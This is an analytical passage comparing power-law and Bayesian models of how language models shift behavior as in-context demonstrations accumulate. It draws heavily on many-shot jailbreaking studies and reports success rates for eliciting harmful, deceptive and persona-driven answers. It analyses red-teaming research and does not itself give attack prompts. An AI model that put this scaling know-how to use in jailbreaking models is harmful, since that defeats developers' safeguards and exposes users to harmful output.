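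A correlation of 0.98 does little to distinguish between growth rules. In the table of three rules above, the probabilities for constant evidence per demonstration and constant evidence per doubling also have a correlation of 0.98, even though one reaches log-odds of 30 and the other only 3. Constant evidence per demonstration and square-root growth have a correlation above 0.99. Any curve that starts low, ends high and crosses one half in about the right place will do well on this measure. Comparing log-odds would be a much harder test, especially at the ends of the curve.

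Bigelow and colleagues divided the data into ten parts, nearly all containing three neighboring steering strengths, and predicted each part from the other nine. The data used for fitting still included every value of n from 0 to 128 at other strengths. The test therefore shows that curves measured at some steering strengths predict the curves at others, but not that the first part of a curve predicts the rest. To test that, a researcher would fit the formula to prompts of up to, say, 16 demonstrations and forecast the results at 64 and 128.

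Bigelow and colleagues also did not report how well other formulas fit the same data. The most useful comparison would be with β fixed at 1, which would show how much letting β vary improves the predictions. Their results are good evidence that a smooth curve in log-odds describes the switch and that a few parameters can cover many conditions, but they don't establish whether later demonstrations add less evidence.

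### Why later examples might count for less

If the returns do diminish, it may be because the demonstrations repeat each other. A persona set contains many statements about one trait, and after someone denies that cruelty is wrong, the same person's denial that theft is wrong adds little evidence. By a standard statistical formula for correlated measurements, if every pair of demonstrations has a correlation of 0.1, ten carry as much information as 5.3 independent ones, a hundred carry as much as 9.2, and no number can carry more than 10. Uniform redundancy therefore produces a ceiling, so steady growth as n^β would need a more gradual mixture of old and new information. If redundancy is the cause, more varied demonstrations should raise the curve.

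The reader may also be unsure how the examples came about. Someone might have taken an ordinary person's answers and kept only the ones that sound nihilistic. If there is a 1 percent chance of this when the person is not a nihilist, the examples together can never add more than about 4.6 to the log-odds, because selection would explain all of them. The examples then share a cause, so they are no longer independent given the hypothesis, and a Bayesian reasoner should discount them.

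Uncertainty about the alternative can also make each demonstration add less evidence than the last. In the earlier example with two rivals, the evidence per demonstration soon settled at a steady rate, but with a whole range of rivals it can keep shrinking. Suppose a non-nihilist's chance of giving each fitting answer is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of n fitting answers in a row from such a person is then 1/(n + 1). If a nihilist always gives the fitting answer, the total evidence is the logarithm of n + 1, so each doubling of n adds a nearly constant amount. A long run of fitting answers rules out most alternatives, and the people who remain answer almost exactly as a nihilist would, so further answers do little to distinguish them. If such near-nihilists are much rarer than this uniform range implies, the total evidence can grow faster, roughly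 as the square root of n.

Limited attention, unlike these causes, would be a real departure from Bayesian updating. In a transformer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens by taking a weighted average, normally with weights that add up to one. The average of a hundred identical examples is the same as the average of ten, so the network needs another way to register how many there were. If it does this imperfectly, each new demonstration takes attention away from the earlier ones, and the total evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text would help separate this cause from redundancy, because padding competes for attention without changing how much the demonstrations overlap.

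Finally, averaging across prompts could produce diminishing returns even if no single prompt has them. Bigelow and colleagues fit their formula to averages because they wanted to describe typical behavior. Suppose that all prompts start at a probability of 0.001, and that each demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds in half of them and 0.25 in the other half, so the evidence per demonstration is constant within each prompt. The log-odds of the *average* probability still rise by 3.3 over the first four demonstrations, 3.1 over the next four, 0.5 over the next four and less than 0.1 over the four after that. The rise slows because the faster prompts have finished switching by then, while the slower ones have barely begun. Real prompts from a single persona set probably differ less than this, so the effect would be milder, but it would still push the fitted β below 1. Fitting the log-odds of each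 sequence separately would show how much of the slowdown comes from the model rather than from averaging.

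## Do power laws in many-shot jailbreaking contradict the Bayesian account?

The best-known curves for long prompts come from research on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its developers trained it not to do. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, gave models prompts with up to hundreds of demonstrations of undesirable behavior and measured how unlikely the models found one more answer of the same kind. In all three groups of tasks they tried, the average NLL followed a power law:

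NLL = Cn^(−α) + K

Here C is the size of the falling term at one demonstration, the exponent α sets how fast that term falls, and K is a floor. On a log-log plot, the curve is a straight line if K is zero and flattens as it nears the floor if K is positive.

A power law seems to conflict with the Bayesian account. If every demonstration adds the same evidence, then once the behavior is likely, each further demonstration should divide the NLL by a fixed factor. Under a power law, the number of demonstrations has to double to divide the NLL by a fixed factor, so the NLL falls far more slowly. How serious the conflict is depends on what the NLL contains and what the researchers averaged over.

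### The 2024 measurements

Anil and colleagues used three groups of tasks. These were persona questions answered "Yes" or "No", like those in the moral nihilism set, requests that break developers' usage policies, and innocent questions that the demonstrations answer with insults. They tested the psychopathy questions on five models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 70B. Around 128 demonstrations were enough for all five to answer in character nearly every time. The curves on the log-log plots became straight only after enough demonstrations.

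Power laws also appeared on six harmless question sets covering logic, trivia and common sense. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. That is plausible, but a shared power law is weak evidence for it, because quite different processes can produce power laws.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks. On the Bayesian account, this could mean that larger models get more evidence from each demonstration, but a difference in floors could produce the same pattern. Suppose the falling part is 10/√n in two models, with a floor of 10 in one and 2 in the other. Between 1 and 100 demonstrations, the NLL falls from 20 to 11 in the first and from 12 to 3 in the second. Assuming a floor of zero would give exponents of about 0.13 and 0.30, although the true exponent is 0.5 in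 both. Something like this may happen in practice. On two harmless sets, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, Anil and colleagues could describe an older family of models with one exponent for all sizes and a floor that depended on size. The same formula failed on the psychopathy questions.

A pure power law can't hold for very small n, because n^(−α) grows without limit as n approaches zero, while the NLL of a zero-shot prompt is finite. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a *bounded* power law:

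NLL = C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

This curve starts at C + K when n is zero, stays nearly flat until roughly n_c, and then begins to fall like a power law. It fit the psychopathy data well even for small n. They acknowledge that the good fit may simply be due to the extra parameter.

### What the NLL contains

The NLL converts directly into the probability of answering in character for a yes/no question, but not for a long answer. Anil and colleagues added up the NLL of every token in one answer, and their plot for the policy-breaking requests runs from about 400 to 560. An NLL of 400 is a probability of about 10^−174. A model certain to comply could still give any one wording a probability that small, so most of this NLL comes from the choice of words.

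The NLL also falls by only a small proportion. With K = 0, a drop from 560 to 400 between 1 and 64 demonstrations corresponds to an exponent of about 0.08. Over that range, the power law stays within about 1.5 percent of a curve that falls by the same amount each time the number of demonstrations doubles. Such data can show that the NLL declines smoothly, but they can hardly establish that it follows a power law.

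A replication by Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, has the same problem. They measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every even number of demonstrations from 0 to 48, averaging over 100 target questions at each, and reported the same power-law relationship. On the insult questions, the slope they give implies that the NLL per token fell by at most about 15 percent over the whole range. Their result confirms the direction of the effect on a newer model but adds little evidence about its exact shape.

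Ordinary text may produce a power law on its own. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures the uncertainty about the next token given the n tokens before it, which falls toward a limit as a power of n. A model that predicts text well should therefore predict the wording of a long answer better as the prompt grows, whether or not it is shifting between personas.

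Prompt length may also have an effect of its own. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compares prompts of equal length that hold different numbers of examples. Success rates depended mainly on length and rose sharply near 131,000 tokens. In most studies, n and length increase together, so part of the apparent effect of demonstrations could be an effect of length. This is less of a worry for the persona questions, since 128 of them take up only a few thousand tokens.

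The yes/no questions are therefore the best place to compare the power law with the Bayesian account.

### Counting responses instead

Researchers can also sample responses and count how many are harmful. For deceptive content, Anil and colleagues give these shares for Claude 2.0. The log-odds are calculated from them:

| Demonstrations | Harmful responses | Log-odds | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
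| 8 | 1.2% | −4.4 | – |
| 16 | 5.9% | −2.8 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 18.4% | −1.5 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 36.7% | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| 128 | 51.2% | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 205 | 72.7% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If each demonstration added the same amount of evidence for every request, each doubling of the number of demonstrations would raise the log-odds by twice as much as the last. Here the gains shrink until 128 demonstrations, then grow. The log-odds rise even more slowly on the insult questions, where Claude 2.0 passed 50 percent after about 8 demonstrations and 90 percent only after about 256, a gain of 2.2 over five doublings. However, these percentages are averages over requests that may switch at very different points, which would also flatten the curve.

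More recent models also change gradually, and some remain far from switching. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested prompts with 32 to 256 demonstrations. Success rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were still rising at 256 demonstrations but had reached only 10.7 and 12.1 percent. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5 percent with 64 demonstrations. Another table in the paper gives 63.5 percent as the result for 32, so the exact number of demonstrations behind each rate is uncertain.

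*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. After 256 demonstrations, the score was 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.29 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.24 for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger Qwen model was more resistant, so the 2024 finding that larger models learn faster from demonstrations does not mean they always end up more vulnerable. Success rates and harmfulness scores can't test the power law directly, because it describes NLL. They do suggest that some curves may level off well below certainty. If so, both the power law and the logistic curve need a limit other than 1.

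### A power law also draws an S

An NLL that follows a power law produces an S-shaped curve in probability without any Bayesian assumption. This can be calculated directly from the formula. If C = 6.9, α = 1 and K = 0, the NLL is 6.9/n and the probability is exp(−6.9/n):

| Demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

On a logarithmic axis, this curve starts almost flat, is steepest near 7 demonstrations and then levels off. On a linear axis, it still starts slowly, though only briefly, and is steepest between 3 and 4 demonstrations. An S-shaped curve is therefore not evidence that a model is weighing hypotheses.

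The proportions of the S-curve are more informative. Under this power law, the probability reaches 0.1 at 3 demonstrations, 0.5 at 10 and 0.9 at 65, so rising from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 6.3 times as many demonstrations as reaching 0.5. If every demonstration added the same amount of evidence and the starting probability were the same, the rise would take only 0.64 times as many demonstrations as reaching 0.5. A power law would need an exponent above 5 to rise that sharply.

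The two formulas also give different results for rare behaviors. When K is zero, the ratio of the climb to the wait depends only on α, so lowering a behavior's starting probability delays the switch without making it relatively sharper. With constant evidence, the switch would become relatively sharper as well as later. Researchers could test this by comparing behaviors that start at very different probabilities but have similar exponents or evidence rates.

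### What happens after the switch

The formulas differ most once the behavior is likely. At that point the NLL is nearly equal to the odds *against* the behavior, so any rule for log-odds gives a rule for the NLL:

- If each demonstration adds γ to the log-odds, the NLL shrinks as exp(−γn), an exponential.
- If the evidence grows as γn^β with β below 1, the NLL shrinks as exp(−γn^β), which mathematicians call a stretched exponential.
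- If each *doubling* adds a fixed amount d, the NLL shrinks as a power law with exponent d/0.69.

The next table shows how much these curves differ. All four have a probability of 0.001 after one demonstration and 0.5 after ten. The entries are calculated NLLs, not measurements.

| Demonstrations | Constant per demonstration | Square root of n | Constant per doubling | Power law, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
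| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 10^−10 | 0.00004 | 0.016 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 10^−23 | 10^−8 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

On a log-log plot, the columns for constant evidence and square-root growth bend downward more and more steeply. The column for constant evidence per doubling is a straight line, here with an exponent of 3. The straight lines that Anil and colleagues found on the persona questions therefore count strongly against the simplest Bayesian model, in which every question has the same prior and the same evidence rate.

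A floor on the NLL can hide the difference. If a model answers in character with a probability of at most 0.99, its NLL can't fall below 0.01. With constant evidence, the NLL in this example would fall from 0.69 to 0.01 between the tenth and sixteenth demonstrations, and then stop falling. To identify the growth rule, a study needs many measurements in that range and a model with a very low floor.

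Bigelow and colleagues' formula gives a stretched exponential, not the power law they started from. Their derivation in effect assumes that the evidence from a demonstration is proportional to its NLL. If the formula's own NLL is used throughout, this assumption leads to a power law with an exponent of 1 and constant evidence per doubling, not to γn^β. Once the behavior is likely, the NLL is about 1/odds, so the next demonstration adds g/odds to the log-odds, for some constant g. This is the same as adding g to the odds, so the odds grow in proportion to n and the NLL falls as 1/(gn).

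### Averaging inside the model

Anil and colleagues offer a possible explanation that doesn't involve accumulating evidence. In their toy model of a transformer, early layers gather the information in each demonstration at its last token. One attention head then averages this information, weighting every demonstration equally. Later layers receive information about the demonstrations only through that average.

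The typical distance between the average of n random demonstrations and the average of all possible ones shrinks as 1/√n. To a first approximation, the resulting errors in probability cancel, because noise is as likely to push the average one way as the other. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the function that turns the average into a probability. This error depends on the squared distance, so it shrinks as 1/n. The expected probability therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1 in the notation used here. The NLL does the same, as long as the limit of the expected probability is above zero.

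The toy model can produce the same exponent in a second way. Its attention head always gives some weight to the token that marks the start of the text. As the number of demonstrations n grows, that token's share of the attention and its influence on the answer both shrink roughly as 1/n.

This shows that a power law can arise without Bayesian inference, but it leaves much of the measured curve unexplained. The calculation applies when the average is already close to its limit, so it describes the plateau but explains little about the slow start or the switch. In the first version, curvature can push the probability in either direction, so more demonstrations could make the behavior less likely. The exponent is also always 1, whereas measured exponents vary. *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) measured how prediction error falls with the number of examples on three kinds of task.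 The exponent was 0.98 for linear regression, where averaging out noise is a natural explanation, but 0.51 for a version in which few inputs matter and 0.43 for decision trees. Anil and colleagues left tests of their two mechanisms for future work.

### Averaging across questions

The analysis adds another kind of averaging, since Anil and colleagues report the mean NLL over many target questions and many draws of demonstrations. If demonstrations add evidence faster for some questions than for others, the mean can follow a power law even though no single question's NLL does.

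For one choice of evidence rates, the result is exactly the bounded power law. Anil and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose the NLL above the floor for each question is C·exp(−γn), with a different γ for each question. Suppose also that γ follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with density

n_c^α γ^(α−1) exp(−n_c γ) / Γ(α)

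where Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability equal to one. Multiplying this density by exp(−γn) and integrating over all positive γ gives the average decay:

n_c^α / (n_c + n)^α = (1 + n/n_c)^(−α)

Multiplying by C and adding K gives the formula that Anil and colleagues fitted. The exponent α is the shape parameter of the gamma distribution, and the mean evidence rate is α/n_c. A small α means that many questions have rates close to zero.

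The match is exact for exponential decay, but with constant evidence the NLL decays exponentially only *after* a question has switched. Before that, it falls in nearly a straight line. The power law survives this complication, as another calculation shows. Suppose every question starts at a probability of 0.001 and the rates follow a gamma distribution with α = 1 and a mean of 0.5:

| Demonstrations | Mean NLL | Questions that have not switched | NLL of the median question |
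|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 24% | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 13% | 10^−12 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 7% | 10^−27 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 3% | 10^−57 |

Each doubling of the number of demonstrations roughly halves the mean NLL, as in a power law with an exponent of 1. Nearly all of the mean comes from the shrinking minority of questions that have not switched. The median question switches after about 20 demonstrations, and its NLL falls exponentially after that.

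In this explanation, the power law comes from questions on which the demonstrations have very little influence. If questions differed only in their starting probabilities and all had the same evidence rate, the mean NLL would still eventually fall exponentially, unless the starting log-odds had an extremely long tail.

That makes the explanation more believable for some data than for others. For the persona questions, it requires only a moderate number of slow cases, although the example above has too many. About a tenth of its questions would not have switched by 128 demonstrations, while the models that Anil and colleagues tested were close to 100 percent by then. For the long answers, a mixture with no floor would need an α of about 0.1 or less. In a gamma distribution with α = 0.1, more than half of the questions have evidence rates below 1 percent of the mean. It seems more likely that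 those curves mostly reflect how predictable the wording is.

### A proven case from repeated sampling

Researchers could directly check a similar effect in a different setting. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that make many independent attempts at the same problem and succeed if any attempt does. Earlier work had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, k.

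This was puzzling because the chance that k attempts at one problem all fail is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and this shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer and colleagues tested small Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and leading models of the time on 159 jailbreaking prompts. They found that the chance of every attempt failing did decline exponentially on each problem. The power law came from a minority of problems with a tiny p, which remained unsolved after many attempts.

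They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law implies a density of that form. For Llama 3 8B, however, the average fell faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no long tail of hard cases.

Repeated sampling differs from in-context learning because the attempts are independent, so p never changes, whereas demonstrations stay in the prompt and change the model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also average the success rates before taking the logarithm, while Anil and colleagues average the logarithms. The two methods nearly agree once success on every question is close to certain, but before that, a few questions with low success rates affect the average of the logarithms much more.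 Schaeffer and colleagues' result shows that a power law in an average is poor evidence of a power law in each case, but these differences mean it does not show that many-shot curves arise in the same way.

With a finite number of cases, a power law of this kind must eventually break down. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which also deals with repeated sampling, calls it a "fake power-law". In that paper, the share of prompts that have resisted every attempt so far follows the power law until the single hardest prompt dominates, then falls exponentially. The break comes later for larger sets of prompts. If a mixture of constant evidence rates produces the many-shot curves, the mean NLL should also change from a power law to exponential decay, and the change should come later for larger sets of questions.

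### What data on single questions would show

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a separate curve for each question. They could take a few hundred persona questions, place each after the same growing series of demonstrations, and record the log-odds of the answer that fits the persona after each added demonstration. Repeating this with many different series would show how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from the sets of demonstrations.

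If the power law arises because each demonstration adds a constant amount of evidence, at a rate that varies across questions, each question's log-odds should rise in roughly a straight line, faster for some questions than for others. The same slow questions should account for most of the remaining NLL in every series. If each successive demonstration adds less evidence, the lines for individual questions should flatten. If the model averages its demonstrations as in the toy model, each question's log-odds should approach its own limit, and the differences between series should shrink as n grows.

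Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than raw data, so single questions are a demanding test of it. An easier check is to plot the median NLL next to the mean. Under a mixture of constant rates, the median should fall exponentially while the mean follows a power law. If every question follows the same power law, the two should run parallel on logarithmic axes. Anil and colleagues calculated an NLL for every answer before averaging, so the check would need no new experiment if they kept those values.

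## Which formula fits and forecasts the curves best?

Arora and colleagues derived a formula for the whole curve from Bayes' rule, then compared it with the power law and bounded power law from the jailbreaking research and with a logistic baseline of their own. This baseline is an S-curve in the NLL, plotted against the logarithm of n, so it differs from the logistic curve for probability used so far. In their September 2025 revision, they score each formula on how closely it fits a complete curve and how well it forecasts the rest of a curve from the first few points.

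### The Bayesian law for two tasks

Suppose a model considers only a target task, with prior probability ρ, and one rival. Each demonstration has probability P+ under the target and P− under the rival. After n demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives the target a weight of ρ·P+^n and the rival a weight of (1 − ρ)·P−^n. Arora and colleagues multiply n by a coefficient K, which measures how efficiently the model learns from each demonstration. (It has nothing to do with the K in the power law, which is a floor on the NLL.) The probability of the next demonstration is the average of P+ and P−, using these weights:

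p = [ρ·P+^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ)·P−^(Kn+1)] / [ρ·P+^(Kn) + (1 − ρ)·P−^(Kn)]

Now let q be the target's share of the total weight, which is the model's belief in the target. Dividing the target's weight by the rival's and taking logarithms gives

log-odds of q = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + K·ln(P+/P−)·n

This is the constant-evidence account again, with b = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) and γ = K·ln(P+/P−). The formula for p simplifies to

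p = P− + (P+ − P−)q

The probability therefore starts just above P− and levels off at P+. With ρ = 0.01, P+ = 0.9, P− = 0.3 and K = 0.5, each demonstration adds 0.55 to the log-odds of the target:

| Demonstrations | Log-odds of belief | Belief in target | Probability of fitting answer | Log-odds of fitting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 0.01 | 0.31 | −0.82 |
| 4 | −2.40 | 0.08 | 0.35 | −0.62 |
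| 8 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.57 |
| 16 | 4.19 | 0.985 | 0.89 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 6.39 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 2.19 |

Belief reaches one half at n = 8.4, where the probability of the fitting answer is 0.6, midway between its floor and ceiling. That probability passes 0.5 earlier, after about 7.1 demonstrations.

Reading evidence directly from behavior can mislead, as the last column shows. The log-odds of belief rise by 2.2 from each row to the next, but the log-odds of the answer rise by 0.20, 0.90, 1.29, 0.53 and 0.08. A researcher who ignored the floor and ceiling would think that evidence accumulation sped up and then nearly stopped. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues has no ceiling, so a plateau slightly below 1 could push their fitted β below 1 even if every demonstration added the same amount of evidence.

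### Identical examples and tied parameters

Arora and colleagues' proof of the law assumes that the target can produce only one example, so every demonstration in the prompt is the same. The proof needs this assumption because, with varied demonstrations, the expected probability of the next one would be the expected value of a ratio, which generally does not equal the ratio of the expected values.

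The assumption affects the evidence rate because the formula takes the logarithm of an average probability, whereas the correct rate for varied demonstrations is an average of logarithms. In the earlier example, a nihilist gives a certain answer 90 percent of the time, and other people give it half the time. With K = 1, the formula gives an evidence rate of 0.49, but the correct rate is 0.37. Setting K to about 0.74 corrects the rate. A fitted K somewhat below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model updates too little, although a K far below 1 is harder to explain this way.

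With more than two tasks, the formula needs the probability of each task's examples under every task. For five tasks, that means 25 probabilities, five priors and K, or 31 parameters in all. The curves directly show only five of the 25 probabilities, as their plateaus. The other 20 can take arbitrary values and the formula will still fit the curves.

Arora and colleagues therefore tie parameters together. In their main version, every wrong task assigns the same probability to examples from the true one. This leaves 16 parameters, close to the 15 of the power law and below the 20 of the bounded and logistic formulas. It also reduces the general formula to the two-task one, because wrong tasks that all lose weight at the same rate are equivalent to a single wrong task. In an alternative version, each task assigns one shared probability to the examples of all the others.

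### A test bed with known tasks

For a controlled test, Arora and colleagues used GINC (Generative In-Context Learning), the type of artificial text that Xie and colleagues designed for their small-model experiments. The text comes from five hidden Markov models, each used equally often. Arora's team trained networks with 1 to 16 layers and the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each test prompt joins sequences of 3 to 10 tokens from one of the five hidden Markov models. The curve shows the probability that the network gives to the correct last token of each sequence. Networks with one or two layers did not learn from the examples, so the averages exclude them.

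The error measure is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and measured probabilities, divided by the average measured probability. An error of 0.03 means that the formula typically misses by 3 percent of the average. Because the measure uses probabilities instead of NLL, changes on a plateau near 1 barely affect it. The comparison is therefore a weak test of how well the formulas fit the tail of the curve, where constant evidence and a power law differ most.

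### Similar fits, different forecasts

These are the average errors for networks of different sizes trained with about equal amounts of computation:

| Formula | Parameters for five tasks | Error on full curves | Error when forecasting from the first 5% of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
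| Bayesian, main version | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Bayesian, alternative tying | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0603 |
| Bayesian, untied | 31 | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |

The formulas fit the full curves almost equally well. Their forecasts differ much more, and the main Bayesian version's error is about a fifth lower than the power law's. But the untied Bayesian law, which is closest to the original theorem, forecasts worst even though its fit is among the best. Good forecasts therefore depend at least as much on the restrictions on the parameters as on Bayes' rule.

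The reason is probably overfitting. If the prompts fill the networks' 1,024-token window, the first 5 percent of a curve covers about a dozen three-token sequences, or only four or five ten-token ones. Many different S-curves pass close to so few points. The main Bayesian version may have done best partly because its shape is not very flexible.

Its lead also depends on the cutoff. Averaging the results that Arora and colleagues list for each network size gives:

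| Share of the curve used | Bayesian, main version | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0493 | 0.0621 | 0.1138 | 0.0814 |
| 10% | 0.0439 | 0.0415 | 0.0572 | 0.0611 |
| 20% | 0.0347 | 0.0342 | 0.0356 | 0.0354 |
| 50% | 0.0295 | 0.0288 | 0.0287 | 0.0286 |

With 10 percent of the points, the power law is already slightly ahead, and with half of them the Bayesian law is last by a trivial margin. The paper's summary table instead shows a clear Bayesian lead at 10 percent, with an error of 0.0467 against about 0.066 for the other three formulas. But the full-curve errors in that table match those of a separate set of networks, all trained for the same number of steps, and Arora and colleagues say the smaller ones were significantly undertrained. The Bayesian lead at 5 percent appears in both sets, which suggests that the tied Bayesian law forecasts best from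 very little data.

GINC also allows a check on the Bayesian formula's priors, which the other formulas lack. Since the five sources are equally common, the fitted priors should be equal, and they were roughly so, though noisy. K rose with sequence length and, roughly, with network depth, which makes sense if longer sequences carry more information and larger networks use it better. This supports the Bayesian reading, but equal priors are an easy test to pass. The five sources share one design, so their curves may look alike, and a symmetric fit would then give equal priors regardless. Training text with one common source and several rare ones would provide a stricter test.

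Further training that favored one of the five sources raised the full-curve errors to about 0.07 or 0.085, depending on the method, but the formulas remained nearly tied.

### Seven real models

Arora and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used six sets of questions, which covered common sense, logic, three personas and requests that models should refuse. For each pairing of a model with a question set, they built 50 prompts that filled the available context. The average errors on full curves were:

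- logistic: 0.1599
- Bayesian: 0.1628
- bounded power law: 0.1637
- power law: 0.1675

Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The small difference between the logistic and Bayesian formulas was, in favor of the logistic.

The evidence for even this ranking is weak. Almost two-thirds of the Bayesian law's total error comes from the harmful requests, where every formula did badly. On Gemma 2B, for example, all four had errors above 1, so the typical miss was larger than the average probability. Without the harmful requests, the average errors are 0.071 for the Bayesian law, 0.070 for the power law and just under 0.068 for the other two. The power law ranks last overall because of a single case, the harmful requests on Gemma 7B. If only that case is removed, the power law and the Bayesian law have the same average error, about 0.156.

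For the persona questions, the errors average 0.054 for the Bayesian law and the power law and 0.050 for the other two. The Bayesian law has no advantage on the kind of data that inspired the account of sudden persona switches. These errors measure only how well each law fits the full curves. Arora and colleagues suggest using the Bayesian approach to predict safety failures in long conversations, but their evidence that it forecasts better comes from small networks trained on artificial text.

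### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the mechanism

The two-task law has four free parameters: ρ, P+, P− and K. An S-curve has about as many visible features: where it starts, where it ends, when it climbs and how steeply. The law will therefore fit almost any smooth S-curve well, whether or not the model that produced it weighs hypotheses. For example, a network could average two behaviors and shift from one to the other along a logistic curve for reasons unrelated to evidence, and it would still follow the same equation.

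The fitted values of the coefficient K are more informative than how well the formula fits. If a model fully updated on each demonstration, K would be about 1. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, K was 0.026 on the narcissism questions, 0.064 on psychopathy and 0.067 on Machiavellianism, but 1.54 on the logic questions. Taken literally, the three persona values mean that each demonstration has only 3 to 7 percent of its full effect. The theory does not predict these values, and a model that discards over 90 percent of the evidence is Bayesian only in a loose sense.

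A good power-law fit is no more conclusive, because different processes can produce power laws. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review of where power laws come from, gives the example of random typing, which produces word frequencies that follow a power law much as those of real languages do.

Arora and colleagues say that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how real models behave, but that they have not proved the models to be Bayesian learners, because non-Bayesian formulas fit equally well. They add that existing proofs concern toy models far simpler than those trained on natural language at web scale.

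Anil and colleagues' toy attention model predicts a plain power law. Formulas with finite limits at both ends fit the curves of real models better, so Arora and colleagues conclude that the toy model can't capture the real mechanism.

The better fit of the bounded and logistic formulas is weaker evidence for them than it seems. Both contain the plain power law as a special case, which they approach as n_c shrinks toward zero while C·n_c^α stays fixed, so with perfect fitting they can never do worse than the power law on a full curve. The improvement also varies by model family. On the persona questions, the average error for the four Llama models falls from 0.028 with the power law to 0.021 with either of the other formulas, but for the three Gemma models it stays at about 0.088.

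The toy model can have two limits as well. In the version where the start-of-text token always keeps some attention, suppose that it has as much weight as s demonstrations. Its share of the attention after n demonstrations is then

s/(s + n) = 1/(1 + n/s)

This share is 1 when n is zero and approaches zero as n grows. It has exactly the form of the bounded power law, with n_c = s and an exponent of 1. The plain power law approximates it only when n is large. The results of Arora and colleagues are good evidence that a plain power law doesn't describe the whole curve, but they don't rule out averaging by attention. A better test of averaging would be to check whether the exponent is 1 when n is large.

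### Other formulas, and curves that fall

Later studies have proposed further formulas, mostly for accuracy. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models trained on DNA, and the Qwen3 language models on inferring rules for strings of bits. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. It passed 40 percent at 128 demonstrations in the larger Evo2 models and approached 35 percent in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This straight-line trend can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. The middle of an S-curve on a logarithmic axis is also nearly straight, so these data are consistent with several of the formulas above.

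*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts performance from context length and training compute. Its formula, fitted to 12 Llama-2 models, had an average error of only 0.010 on arithmetic. The first few demonstrations helped a lot and later ones added little. Much of the curve is therefore flat, which makes it easier to fit.

Research on training shows that a close fit to early data is weak evidence that a curve will forecast well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracks benchmark scores as reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding good outputs, uses more computation. A straight line and an S-curve, both drawn against the logarithm of computation, fit the early scores about equally well. The two curves then diverged, and the better forecast varied by training run and benchmark. Forecasting the effect of more demonstrations in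 a prompt poses the same statistical problem, although prompting is different from training.

Information from other curves can make a forecast more stable. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) uses this approach with a model that predicts medical outcomes from gene activity. It measures performance with 10, 15, 20 and 25 patients in the context and fits an inverse power law to the four points. Curves from earlier groups of patients supply a prior for the law's parameters, which steers the fit away from unlikely shapes. The same approach might help with the untied Bayesian law, whose hidden parameters the first few demonstrations can't determine. Researchers could learn a prior from many persona curves and use it to forecast a new one.

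Comparing models with an ideal learner leaves even less room for adjustment. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gives language models points from functions drawn from a known distribution. It compares the models' prediction errors with those of Gaussian-process regression, a Bayesian method suited to that distribution. The ideal curve comes from the task itself, so no fitted coefficient can hide any shortfall in a model's predictions.

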